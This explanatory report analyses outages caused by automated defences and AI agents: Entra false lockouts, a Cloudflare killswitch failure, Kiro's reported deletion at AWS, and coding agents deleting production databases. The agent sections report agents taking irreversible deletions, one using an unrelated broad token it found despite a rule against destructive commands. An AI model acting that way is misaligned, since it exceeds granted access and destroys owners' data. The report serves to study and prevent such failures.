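Two outages in 2025 happened without an attack, unlike the 18 lockouts in Enriquez's laboratory, which followed a simulated one. In April, Microsoft's handling of its own sign-in tokens led Entra to lock legitimate users out of their accounts at many organisations. In December, Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for other companies' websites, broke part of its service while protecting customers from a newly disclosed software flaw.

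### A false alarm about stolen passwords

On 18 April 2025, Microsoft found that it had been recording some users' refresh tokens in its internal logs, which normally contain only details about the tokens. It stopped the logging and invalidated the tokens as a precaution. According to its notice to customers, which Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reproduces, the invalidation "inadvertently generated alerts" that the users' credentials might have been compromised. Microsoft had no sign that anyone had misused the tokens.

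Entra combines such alerts into a risk level for each user, and each customer's own policy sets the response when that user next signs in. Microsoft's options include blocking the user until someone deals with the risk, or only until the user completes a secure password change. Organisations that had chosen the first option found staff shut out over a holiday weekend.

Microsoft dates the alerts to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April, but the administrator who writes for Office 365 for IT Pros lost access on Saturday 19 April. According to the audit log, a component called MACE Credential Revocation cancelled the account's tokens at 05:01 UTC that day, about a minute after it first appeared in the organisation's directory. The security company SOCRadar also dates the surge of alerts to about 19 April, so Microsoft's date is probably a day late. Many administrators blamed the new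 component, but Microsoft may have used it to carry out the invalidation, so both explanations could be right.

Microsoft said the lockouts affected "a small percentage of users" but gave no count. Administrators' reports vary widely. Office 365 for IT Pros had one blocked account, and an administrator quoted in TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* had about half a dozen. *Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout* (Apostol, 2025) relayed reports that one provider lost access to about a third of its accounts within an hour and that another received more than 20,000 alerts overnight. People with the worst problems were the most likely to post about them, so these reports are a poor guide to the typical organisation's experience.

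Administrators had to judge the alerts with little help. Microsoft's service health page showed nothing. Its support staff told one customer that an access policy was responsible and another that there was a regional outage, although nobody had logged one. So administrators compared notes on Reddit, where several clues pointed to a false alarm:

- The flagged accounts had no risky sign-ins and no other warnings. This is weak evidence, because a thief may hold a password for weeks before using it.
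- The users had little in common, whereas a targeted attack might have concentrated on one department.
- Some of the passwords were unique to the account and unused elsewhere. That rules out a leak from another website, though a fake login page could still have captured them.
- Entra had also flagged people who sign in without a password, as Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports. This was the best clue, since a password leak should not have exposed them.

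The simultaneous alerts in unrelated organisations pointed to a common source, but the alerts could still have been true. If Microsoft had just loaded a newly discovered collection of stolen passwords, it would have caused a burst of true alerts much like this one. SANS Internet Storm Center's *SANS Stormcast Monday, April 21st* (2025) still told administrators not to ignore the alerts. Its host suggested asking users to change their passwords and finding a way to keep the accounts working, because few businesses can run with a third of their users disabled.

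Administrators restored access by marking the affected users as safe or resetting their passwords. Petri advises checking the "Risk last updated" time first and clearing only the accounts that fit this incident, because the same list could include someone whose password really had leaked. Microsoft offers a script that dismisses the risk for every flagged user in a directory. Running it would have been the quickest remedy that weekend, but it would also have let any intruders back into accounts that really were compromised.

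The administrator at Office 365 for IT Pros suspected a false alarm but reset the password anyway through the self-service page, which ended the block. Microsoft's *Configure and enable risk policies* recommends letting users restore their own access in this way rather than blocking them, which Microsoft acknowledges sometimes stops legitimate users. For staff without passwords, it recommends blocking at high risk until an administrator has investigated, so the people whose alerts were least believable had the slowest way to regain access. Microsoft has since previewed an option for restoring access that works with every sign-in method.

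### Cloudflare turns off a testing tool

In early December 2025, a critical flaw became public in React, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall checks the data that visitors send to a site for attacks, and at the time it held up to 128 kilobytes of each request for inspection. Cloudflare (2025) decided to raise this limit to one megabyte, the most that many React-based sites accept by default, and released the change gradually.

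During the release, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it did not affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off on 5 December. They made this second change through a separate settings system, which updates every server within seconds.

The engineers followed the written procedure and used a "killswitch", built to disable a misbehaving rule quickly. The switch had worked several times before, but nobody had used it on a rule that starts another set of rules. Because of a bug that had been in the code for years, the software skipped the rule but then tried to read the results of the rules it had not run, found nothing and returned an error to the visitor.

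The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was normal a minute later. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who used both Cloudflare's managed firewall rules and the older version of its traffic-handling software. These customers account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

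The reversal took one minute, but it started 21 minutes after the alerts, even though Cloudflare says it identified the problem shortly after making the change. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published two weeks later, partly explains the delay. In this outage and an earlier one, the company's own security controls kept staff from tools they needed for the repair, and some internal systems had also gone down.

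Cloudflare's earlier outage, on 18 November, lasted about two hours and ten minutes. It began with an automatic update to the bot-detection software, which spread through the network in the same way as the change in the later outage. Cloudflare releases new software first to its employees, then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on the free plan, and it can withdraw a faulty release automatically. Changes to settings skipped these stages because speed is useful against an attack, although Cloudflare now says that near-instant release is "rarely necessary".

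Cloudflare had begun extending the stages to settings after the November outage but had not finished by 5 December. It therefore knew about the danger for 17 days while its engineers kept using the fast system for routine work. A temporary ban on settings changes that could wait would have caused little disruption and stopped this one. Cloudflare froze changes to its network after the second outage.

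By spring 2026, Cloudflare had finished the repairs it had promised, a little later than planned. It says most of its internal settings changes now go out in stages, with monitoring and automatic reversal. If a server receives settings it cannot read, it keeps the last ones that worked. Staff have backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April. Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage on 20 February to a change made under the repair programme. The change was meant to replace a manual process with a safer automatic one.

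### What an approver would have seen

The Entra lockouts were all based on the same incorrect evidence. At Cloudflare, the threat was real and the response was sensible, but a change made during the response reached every server before anyone could see its effect. An approval step probably would not have prevented either outage.

Suppose the furniture wholesaler had 130 accounts flagged that Saturday, about a third of its staff, and its security contractor had to approve each lockout. Each request reads "leaked credentials, high risk" and comes from Microsoft, a credible source. An analyst who sees one such request for an ordinary account should approve it, and the 130th request looks just like the first. If five analysts share the queue, they may all fail to notice how long it is. Microsoft's notification emails don't help much either, because Microsoft combines users into one email only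 if they were flagged within the same five seconds.

Judging lockout requests one at a time hides the risk that many will be wrong for the same reason. If this type of alert has been right 95% of the time and its errors are unrelated, 130 lockouts will include about six or seven mistakes, which the helpdesk can fix in a morning. If the errors all have one cause, there is a 95% chance that every lockout is justified and a 5% chance that all 130 are wrong. The average number of mistakes is 6.5 in both cases, but only shared errors could shut down the company. The threshold formula from the Defender case doesn't account for this risk because it treats each lockout separately.

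Requiring approval would have helped by accident, because an analyst who got to the requests at nine o'clock might have read by then that other organisations had the same problem. If the passwords really had leaked, though, the delay would have given a thief four hours to use them.

Microsoft could also have required approval before it invalidated the tokens. But the approver would have seen a cautious response to a logging mistake, with no mention of alerts, because nobody expected any. At Cloudflare, a second engineer would have read that a colleague wanted to turn off an unused internal tool with a well-tried switch. The one useful question was how many servers would get the change in the first minute. Software can check this every time and block the change if it would reach all of them.

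### Caps, and a search for one cause

The wholesaler's mailbox playbook already needs approval before it suspends a fifth account in an hour. A cap like this limits the damage from a fault nobody anticipated, because it depends only on how much the software has done.

Reaching the cap also means that the lockouts almost certainly have one cause, which may be an attack on many accounts or a fault in the detector. If the wholesaler normally locks two accounts a month, five unrelated lockouts would fall within the same hour less than once in ten billion years. So the message to the person on call should show all the accounts together and ask which cause it is.

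The company can set the cap slightly above the highest number of justified lockouts in any hour of the past year. Administrators, who are few, need a separate, lower cap. Each cap has to cover the combined lockouts from every tool that can lock an account. Otherwise, with a cap of four, the playbook, Defender and an Entra policy could each lock four people, for a total of twelve.

When the playbook reaches the cap, it can switch to a milder action instead of doing nothing, so that a real intruder benefits less from the cap. From the fifth account on, it could end the user's sessions and require a second factor and a new password, which most genuine users can manage but most intruders cannot. The person on call then decides whether to resume full lockouts.

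A cap on lockouts within one company also misses a fault that locks out only a few accounts at each of many companies. The administrator at Office 365 for IT Pros had one blocked account, too few to trigger any sensible cap. A contractor that looks after 300 companies could see one lockout at each of 200 of them, so it also needs to count lockouts across all its customers.

Once a cap has stopped the software, someone has to look for the common cause. A playbook can gather most of the facts beforehand, including whether all the alerts came from the same detector, how many of the accounts show another sign of attack, and what changed in the hour before the first alert. In the April lockouts, it would have found that all the alerts came from one detector, few or no accounts showed another sign of attack, and a Microsoft component had appeared within about a minute of the first alert. Those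 findings would have justified restoring ordinary staff accounts with a password change while analysts kept watching for unusual sign-ins.

Some monitoring products already look for bursts of lockouts. Elastic's ready-made rule *Microsoft Entra ID Exccessive Account Lockouts Detected* does this mainly to catch attackers who try common passwords on many accounts. It would probably have missed the April lockouts, because it counts sign-ins that fail with error 50053, and the one code an administrator reported to TechRadar was 53003, which comes from an access policy. Teams that rely on such a rule should check that it also covers lockouts caused by their own defences.

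### Gradual release under pressure

In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices worldwide (McManus, 2024, *Global outage should make us question the wisdom of AI*). Security changes like this are tempting to rush because any delay gives attackers more time, but the delay from a staged release can be short.

Cloudflare could have sent its second change to 1% of its servers, then to 10% after five minutes and to the rest five minutes later, with an automatic reversal if errors rose. The failure would then have reached a hundredth as much traffic for a fifth as long, causing about one five-hundredth of the harm. Most customers would have received the change ten minutes later. That delay hardly matters for a flaw that has been public for days, and it would not have mattered here because the change gave customers no protection. Cloudflare had released the urgent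 change in stages, but it sent this one everywhere at once, although it could have waited until the next day.

Rollout stages can be shorter during an attack, but they must last long enough for a fault to show. Cloudflare's alerts took about three minutes to detect a failure across the whole network, and a failure on 1% of servers is harder to detect unless the monitor compares those servers with the rest. The first group of servers must also resemble the others. The bug affected only servers that ran the older version of Cloudflare's software with the managed rules, so a trial on servers with the newer version would not have revealed it.

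Microsoft could have used the same method in April. If it had first invalidated the tokens of a few hundred users and checked how Entra responded, it would have seen the false alerts while there were still few of them. Microsoft had no evidence of misuse, so it could probably have spent a few hours on the trial.

Companies will face this choice more often as AI finds flaws faster. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story published by KSL in November 2026, reports that organisations are racing to repair vulnerabilities found by AI, and that the repairs can themselves cause outages. It gives the example of the US National Security Agency, which lost an internal network for classified messages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed repairs to the programming language PHP, after which some systems did "not come back up". AI had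 helped find the PHP flaws. This is one official's explanation, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own outage that month.

Speed also matters because attackers can learn from a published fix. According to the same story, Google has found them using language models to identify the flaw a fix repairs, which they could then exploit on servers that haven't been updated. The wholesaler can still install the PHP update on one of its web servers, restart it and place a test order before updating the others. That takes perhaps fifteen minutes and would show whether the server fails to come back up.

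### A tested way back

A company that locks accounts automatically needs an equally quick way to unlock them. At three minutes per account, the wholesaler's administrators would need six and a half hours to restore all 130. Microsoft's script would take minutes, but it clears everybody. A better script would restore only users flagged by a specified detector during a set period, and would leave out anyone with a second sign of attack. The company should write this script and try it on test accounts before it is needed.

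A recovery procedure must also work while the system it repairs is down. During Cloudflare's November outage, customers who weren't already signed in to its control panel could not get in to change their settings, because the login page used Cloudflare's own bot check, which was down. The wholesaler would have the same problem if its only instructions for unlocking Entra accounts were in a SharePoint folder that requires an Entra login. Printing the instructions and keeping an emergency administrator account outside the blocking policy, which Microsoft recommends, would solve this.

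Finally, the company has to decide what happens when the protective software fails and there is no earlier version to return to. Cloudflare now decides for each service whether traffic should pass with reduced checks or stop. The wholesaler might keep its product pages open for an hour without a working filter, but close the page where customers enter their card details. The managers who own those pages can make that choice in advance, so that the engineer on call doesn't have to guess during an outage.

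## An AI agent allowed to make a repair: AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

Cloudflare's engineers chose the changes that their software delivered too widely. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, reportedly let an AI agent both choose and make a repair to Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending. The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon also sells, which turns requests in ordinary language into commands and runs them.

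### Two accounts of one interruption

The Financial Times published the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon responded in a blog post within a day. The table compares the newspaper's claims, as reported in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, with Amazon's replies.

| | Financial Times, citing employees | Amazon |
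|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| What stopped | A system that customers use | Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions; no customer enquiries |
| Approval | The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
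| Second incident | Another outage, involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer | Not at AWS |

Amazon's account agrees with the others that Cost Explorer stopped working, that AI tools were involved (though Amazon calls this "a coincidence") and that the engineer had broader access than intended. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh, reporting for Reuters, add that the affected region was one of Amazon's two in mainland China. The exact date is not public, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026).

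The length of the outage and the deletion are still formally disputed. In its blog post, Amazon rejects the newspaper's explanation but gives no other duration and doesn't say what Kiro did. Amazon could easily have supplied both if it wanted to correct the record, so the 13 hours and the deletion are probably right. However, the newspaper's sources are anonymous, and Amazon has an interest in protecting its product.

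Amazon called the claim that the second incident affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Neither side has said whether Kiro asked for approval before it deleted anything. The engineer may have approved the deletion, which would make it a person's bad decision, or may have turned off the approval prompt beforehand, in which case nobody reviewed the deletion.

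### Whose permissions an agent uses

An engineer who signs in to AWS takes on a role, which defines what that person may do. Every command carries the role's credentials, and AWS checks whether the role permits it. An AI agent on the engineer's computer normally uses the same credentials, so it can do anything in AWS that the engineer can. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools this way, as an extension of the operator.

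AWS warns on its security blog that an AI agent that inherits an administrator's role has the same permissions without the same judgement, and can send thousands of commands in seconds. Companies give administrators broad roles because they expect a person to recognise a production system and think before deleting it.

Kiro's request for confirmation does not change the role. The request comes from a program the engineer runs, and the engineer can turn it off. Kiro's *Security considerations*, updated in June 2026, warns against using two settings in production that skip confirmation, and tells users that they are responsible for everything Kiro does. It gives the example of a request to "optimize" servers, which might shut down running ones.

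Kiro's *Permissions*, which covers the current versions, describes less obvious ways to skip approval prompts. A user can answer a prompt with "Always allow". Kiro then suggests a saved rule that may be wider than the command the user was asked about, so approving one folder can mean approving every folder. In another mode, a model approves the actions it judges safe. A company's administrators can impose refusals that an engineer's own settings cannot override.

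A two-person rule has the same weakness if it is only a team custom, because AWS will let any engineer whose role permits it delete a system alone.

| Check | Where it works | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation question | In the agent's program | A setting that turns it off, or a hasty "yes" |
| Two-person rule as a custom | In the team's habits | Anyone whose role can make the change alone |
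| AWS rule against deletion by agents | On requests through the connection AWS runs for agents | An agent that sends the command directly |
| Role with no right to delete | On every request to AWS | A second, broader credential |

The third check covers only requests that come through AWS's managed connection for agents. AWS labels those requests, so a company can block deletions there while still letting engineers delete by hand. But coding agents can also run ordinary commands in a terminal, and AWS can't distinguish those from the engineer's own.

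### When deleting looks like the best repair

Deleting a system and rebuilding it is a sound repair because it removes faults that nobody has found. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure for a similar reason after its breach. But a careful engineer builds the replacement and moves users to it before deleting the original. Deleting first leads to the same result but interrupts service until the replacement is ready.

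An agent that judges a repair only by its end state has no reason to prefer one order over the other. Suppose the wholesaler's ordering website has a fault but still works, and an agent has two possible repairs. Correcting a setting has a 70% chance of success and keeps the site running. Deleting and rebuilding has a 95% chance but takes the site offline for three hours. An agent that considers only the chance of success would choose to rebuild.

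Suppose a successful repair is worth 10,000 points and each hour offline subtracts 2,000. Correcting the setting scores 7,000 on average, while rebuilding scores 9,500 − 6,000 = 3,500. Rebuilding is the better plan only if an hour offline subtracts less than about 830. These numbers are invented, and Amazon has not published Kiro's reasoning. But an agent can't weigh the harm of an interruption if its instructions and tools don't indicate it. Interrupting a test copy that nobody uses does no harm, so deleting it is fine.

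In a case from February 2026, such reasoning appeared on the screen. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes how he was moving a website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. That file was on his old computer, so Terraform treated his existing systems as missing and began to create duplicates.

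Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old file across, and the agent put it into use without his noticing. The agent then gave up on removing items one at a time and proposed Terraform's destroy command as "cleaner and simpler". That would have made sense for a list of duplicates, but the list now described the live platform for his online courses. The command deleted the whole platform, including two and a half years of students' work.

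He had read the message and let the agent continue because it sounded logical. The agent had earlier given him better advice, to keep the two projects separate, but he had overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

### The copies that agents could not delete

Two months later, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The account by its founder, Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, can be compared with one from PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

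On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's test environment when a credential failed to match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a credential that would allow the deletion and found a token (an access key for programs) in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole Railway account. With a single request, the agent deleted the production database and the backups stored with it, which took nine seconds by Crane's count.

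Nobody had given the agent that token, but it could read the file containing the token and so had its powers. Limits on the role PocketOS meant the agent to use would have made no difference. The project's instructions prohibited running destructive commands on the company's code unless a user asked, and the agent quoted this rule afterwards in its account of what it had done wrong. That account is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it after the event, but it does show that the model had been given the rule and that the rule did not stop it.

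Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately, so the protection was missing from the route an agent is most likely to take. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the token creation page did not make the choice obvious.

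For a weekend the data seemed to be lost, and Crane went back to a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, so he spent the day helping them rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails. Crane confirmed in a post, reproduced by Tom's Hardware, that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April. Railway keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails, even for customers who haven't set up backups, and probably used these to recover PocketOS's data.

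Grigorev's recovery was similar. The destroy command had deleted his automatic backups along with the database, but AWS support found a copy that he could not see in his account. Restoring it took 24 hours, after he had upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

Both owners got their data back because the provider held a copy that their own credentials could not delete. Neither had known about the copy, so they were lucky, and others may not be. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show, and the show could not air.

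Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours on both routes, and also delays the deletion of backups. Grigorev keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and every night a program restores the latest one and checks that it can read it. The test matters because he had assumed that his old backups would survive. Neither account of the Cost Explorer interruption mentions lost data, which would make it the mildest of these cases, because rebuilding a system takes hours, but nobody can recreate a student's homework from a description of the server that held it.

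### What Amazon changed

After the December incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and trained its staff. The new rule supports the Financial Times's account that no second person had to approve such changes, because Amazon would hardly have needed the rule otherwise.

The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The wording may also let a peer approve access without seeing the specific change. If a colleague at the wholesaler approves an engineer's request for production access "to fix the ordering site", that approval would already cover the engineer's agent deleting the site 20 minutes later. The reviewer needs to see the proposed change, including a list of everything it would delete. Grigorev now works roughly this way. His agent can no longer run Terraform, and he reads each plan and runs the commands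 himself. This leaves the separate problem of how carefully people read such plans.

In March 2026 Amazon had to defend its tools again, this time over its shopping site. The site had four severe incidents in a week, and during one of them shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites press reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting for which the document was prepared.

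Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon considers the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. This is partly right, since the engineer could have made the same mistake by reading the wiki directly. But the engineer might then have noticed how old the page was, which an AI tool's answer can easily leave out.

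Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes internal documents that add "controlled friction" to changes on about 335 critical retail systems. Both can be true, since the reported measure applies based on which system is being changed, not which tool is used. That approach is sensible because a bad change to the checkout does the same harm whether an engineer or an AI tool wrote it.

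### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon mainly argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool, or with none. It is right that this could happen, since an engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand. Ordinary automation, with no language model involved, has also done far worse. In December 2021, a program meant to make Amazon's network more reliable set off a surge of traffic that disrupted Netflix and Disney's parks, as Fortune (2021) reported. Amazon's argument also supports the right fix, a narrower role, which would have stopped the deletion whoever ordered it.

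AWS's defence is weaker as a claim that the agent made no difference. A deployment script would have deleted the environment only if someone had written that step, and perhaps tested it. If the Financial Times is right, Kiro came up with the step while it was working. AWS's own *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* says that people often pause or ask when something looks odd and agents may not, so excess permissions are more dangerous when an agent has them. The broad role would have been an error with a script too, but it was a worse one with an agent.

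When an agent works out the command, a person no longer spends time doing so, which is when many people notice that they are about to do something stupid. In Grigorev's case the agent did that work, and he had only a plausible sentence to judge. The agent's speed matters less, because scripts are just as fast and an engineer can delete a database with one command.

Agents can cause more outages than people even if each change is as safe as a person's, because they make more changes. AWS notes that one agent can propose dozens of code changes in an afternoon. Suppose one change in 1,000 causes an outage. An engineer who makes four changes a day will cause an outage about every 250 working days. If an agent helps the same engineer make 40 changes a day, there will be an outage about every 25 working days.

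Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It has not published the number of changes and failures with and without those tools, so outsiders cannot check this. The outside evidence concerns code, not repairs to live systems. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that CodeRabbit, which sells code review, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many problems in the AI-written ones.

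The largest difference may be how easy it is to hand work over, which is also the hardest to measure. An engineer at Amazon told Nolan that people come to rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Grigorev said that by letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes, he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. He could have made the same mistake with Terraform alone by typing the destroy command with the wrong file in place, but he would have had to choose that command himself. He had asked the agent only to remove the duplicates.

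## Testing language models as response planners

When Grigorev's agent proposed the destroy command, the only check was Grigorev reading it. Some researchers want software to test a model's plan before anyone relies on it. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a system in which a model proposes several next steps after a cyberattack and predicts how much work would remain after each. If the predictions agree, the system picks the step predicted to leave the shortest recovery. If they don't, it tries a proposed step in a replica of the network or asks an expert, and the model then proposes again. Picking a step only adds it to the plan, which goes to a security operator when finished.

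### Steps that bring recovery no closer

A command can't be true or false, so a hallucination in a plan needs a different definition from one in a summary. Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it doesn't shorten the expected time left to complete the recovery:

*E*(time left after the action) ≥ *E*(time left before it)

*E* is the expected value, or average, and both sides assume that every later step is the best available. Patching a flaw that the system never had counts as a hallucinated action because it leaves the time unchanged. Shutting down a machine unrelated to the attack also counts, because someone then has to bring the machine back, which lengthens the time.

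The definition ignores harm that doesn't slow the recovery. At the furniture wholesaler, wiping the file server at once might be the quickest way to a clean network, so it would pass the check even though no lorry could leave in the meantime. Hammar and colleagues say an organisation can add its own constraints to the check, such as keeping a service available to customers.

### When three predictions agree

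Nobody knows the true time left during an incident, so the system treats the model's disagreement with itself as a warning. The model proposes *N* actions and predicts the time left after each, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ. The system then calculates

consistency = exp(−(β/*N*) × the sum of (*T*ᵢ − mean)²)

where the mean is the average of the predictions and β is a positive constant that sets how heavily disagreement counts. Identical predictions give a consistency of 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they spread out.

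Suppose the wholesaler uses β = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6. The model proposes disconnecting the file server, suspending the clerk's account or blocking the intruder's address, and predicts 4, 5 and 6 hours of remaining recovery respectively. The mean is 5, and the squared deviations of 1, 0 and 1 add up to 2. Multiplying by 0.5/3 gives 0.33, and exp(−0.33) is about 0.72. That is above the threshold, so the system chooses to disconnect the file server, which has the shortest predicted recovery.

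If the predictions are 2, 5 and 11 hours, the mean is 6 and the squared deviations are 16, 1 and 25. They add up to 42, the exponent is −7 and the consistency is about 0.001. The system abstains and tests the 2-hour action, the one it would otherwise have chosen. It then adds the result to the model's prompt and asks for three new proposals. This method, which doesn't change the model, is called in-context learning.

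The constant β has to suit the unit, because the first set of predictions would score almost zero if the model gave them in minutes. Predictions of 40, 50 and 60 hours would also score almost zero, although they differ by the same proportion as 4, 5 and 6. Long recoveries therefore trigger more abstentions.

In their experiments, Hammar and colleagues used stricter settings, with β and the threshold both at 0.9, and measured the time left as the number of actions still needed. If the model predicts whole numbers, all three predictions must be identical to reach this threshold, because even 5, 5 and 6 score only 0.82. The paper's example of similar predictions (10, 11 and 12) scores 0.55 and would lead to abstention.

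The score also compares only the predicted times, so three incompatible actions can score 1 if the model predicts the same remaining time for each. If the model misreads the log as showing that the intruder came in through the backup system, it could propose disconnecting the backups, changing their password or blocking their address, and predict 5 hours for each. The score would be 1, but all three actions would be wrong because they rest on the same misreading, just as one false signal locked out many Entra users at once. A consistency of 0.72 also doesn't mean a 72% chance that the action is right, so it can't be used as *p* in the threshold formula from the Defender case.

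### What the guarantee covers

The threshold can come with a mathematical guarantee. The first step is to collect calibration cases in which the action the system would choose is known to be hallucinated. Hammar and colleagues collected theirs by giving the model example incidents and checking its actions by hand. They then calculated the consistency of each case and sorted the scores from lowest to highest.

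Let *n* be the number of cases and κ the largest acceptable chance of letting a hallucinated proposal through. The threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − κ), rounded up, counting from the lowest. For a 5% bound and 19 cases, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest score in the set. A new hallucinated proposal from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest. With 18 cases, the position is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores, so the system would always have to abstain. Hammar and colleagues used 100 cases.

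The guarantee limits how often the system acts on a hallucinated proposal, but not the share of its actions that are wrong, which also depends on how good the model is. The invented figures below assume that the system acts on 5% of the hallucinated proposals and half of the sound ones.

| | Better model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hallucinated proposals | 200 | 800 |
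| Hallucinated and acted on | 10 | 40 |
| Sound and acted on | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong share of actions taken | 2.4% | 29% |

Both systems meet the 5% bound, but the second would badly mislead an operator who took the guarantee to mean that 95% of its steps are right.

The 5% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. With only 19 cases, the true rate has about a 14% chance of being above 10%. With 100 cases, that chance falls to about 2%, which is a good reason to collect far more than the minimum.

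The bound applies to each round separately. If a model responds to feedback with another hallucinated proposal, that proposal could also go undetected. Over three such rounds, the chance that at least one goes undetected could reach about 14%, if the rounds are independent. Useful feedback should make repeated hallucinations rarer, but it also makes the later proposals unlike the calibration cases.

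That resemblance is the assumption most likely to fail. Calibration on old Windows servers is of little use for a cloud service, and a company that replaces its systems or its model should calibrate again.

Hammar and colleagues also prove that repeated feedback eventually leads the model to the best action. The proof assumes that the model learns from evidence as an ideal statistician would, which is a strong assumption for a language model. In their experiments, the gains levelled off after about eight rounds. A team is unlikely to have time to answer eight questions about one step during an incident, and the researchers suggest stopping the loop by hand if it hasn't settled within two to ten rounds.

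### Twelve actions instead of sixteen

The researchers tested the system on 25 incidents from four public datasets. CTU-Malware-2014 covers malware and ransomware on Windows XP servers, and CIC-IDS-2017 covers attacks that flood or break into websites. AIT-IDS-V2-2022 contains attacks in several stages, and CSLE-IDS-2024 contains exploits of known flaws on Linux servers. The datasets have logs but no response plans, so they wrote reference plans by hand.

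A recovery counted as complete when the plan had contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the intruder, closed the weakness and restored the service. "Recovery time" means the number of actions needed. The system averaged 12.02 actions, about 26% fewer than the 16.21 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three comparison models. Hammar and colleagues report reductions of up to 30%. The other two models were OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. All three date from 2025 and newer models have overtaken them, so the comparison can't show whether the method would improve on today's best.

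The system used a much smaller model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with extra training on incident response. When the researchers removed both the predictions and the feedback, its average rose from 12 actions to 21, worse than Gemini's. So the method more than made up for a weak model, which is useful to a company that must keep incident data in-house and can't run a large one. But the comparison was uneven, because the larger models had no special training for the task and, apparently, no feedback on their mistakes. Some of the gain came from having someone point out bad steps.

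Abstention reduced the hallucination rate from 6% to 2%. If each of 12 actions in a plan has an independent 2% chance of being hallucinated, about 22% of plans still contain at least one hallucinated action, compared with 52% at 6%. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. Two or three questions are acceptable for a plan that takes hours to carry out, but not for an urgent containment at night.

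Counting actions gives isolating a laptop the same weight as replacing every server. The results also depend on someone being able to judge whether a step would work. The framework's replica, or digital twin, is a virtual copy of the network on which software can try a step safely. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) extends this idea. Language models propose recovery actions for each part of the network, the system chooses between them by estimating their costs in the twin, and the models turn the selected actions into commands.

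A twin can only reveal problems in the parts of the business that its builders included. If the wholesaler's copy has the file server but not the warehouse's picking lists, disconnecting the server will look harmless. A company without a twin has to ask an expert whenever the model abstains, so each abstention becomes an approval step.

Hammar and colleagues present their plans as a complement to playbooks. The plans are two or three pages long, while some playbooks are 40 or more. They also don't rely on experts to configure them, but this advantage is limited because someone still has to check the calibration cases and either build the twin or answer the questions.

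### Comparing the forecast with what happens

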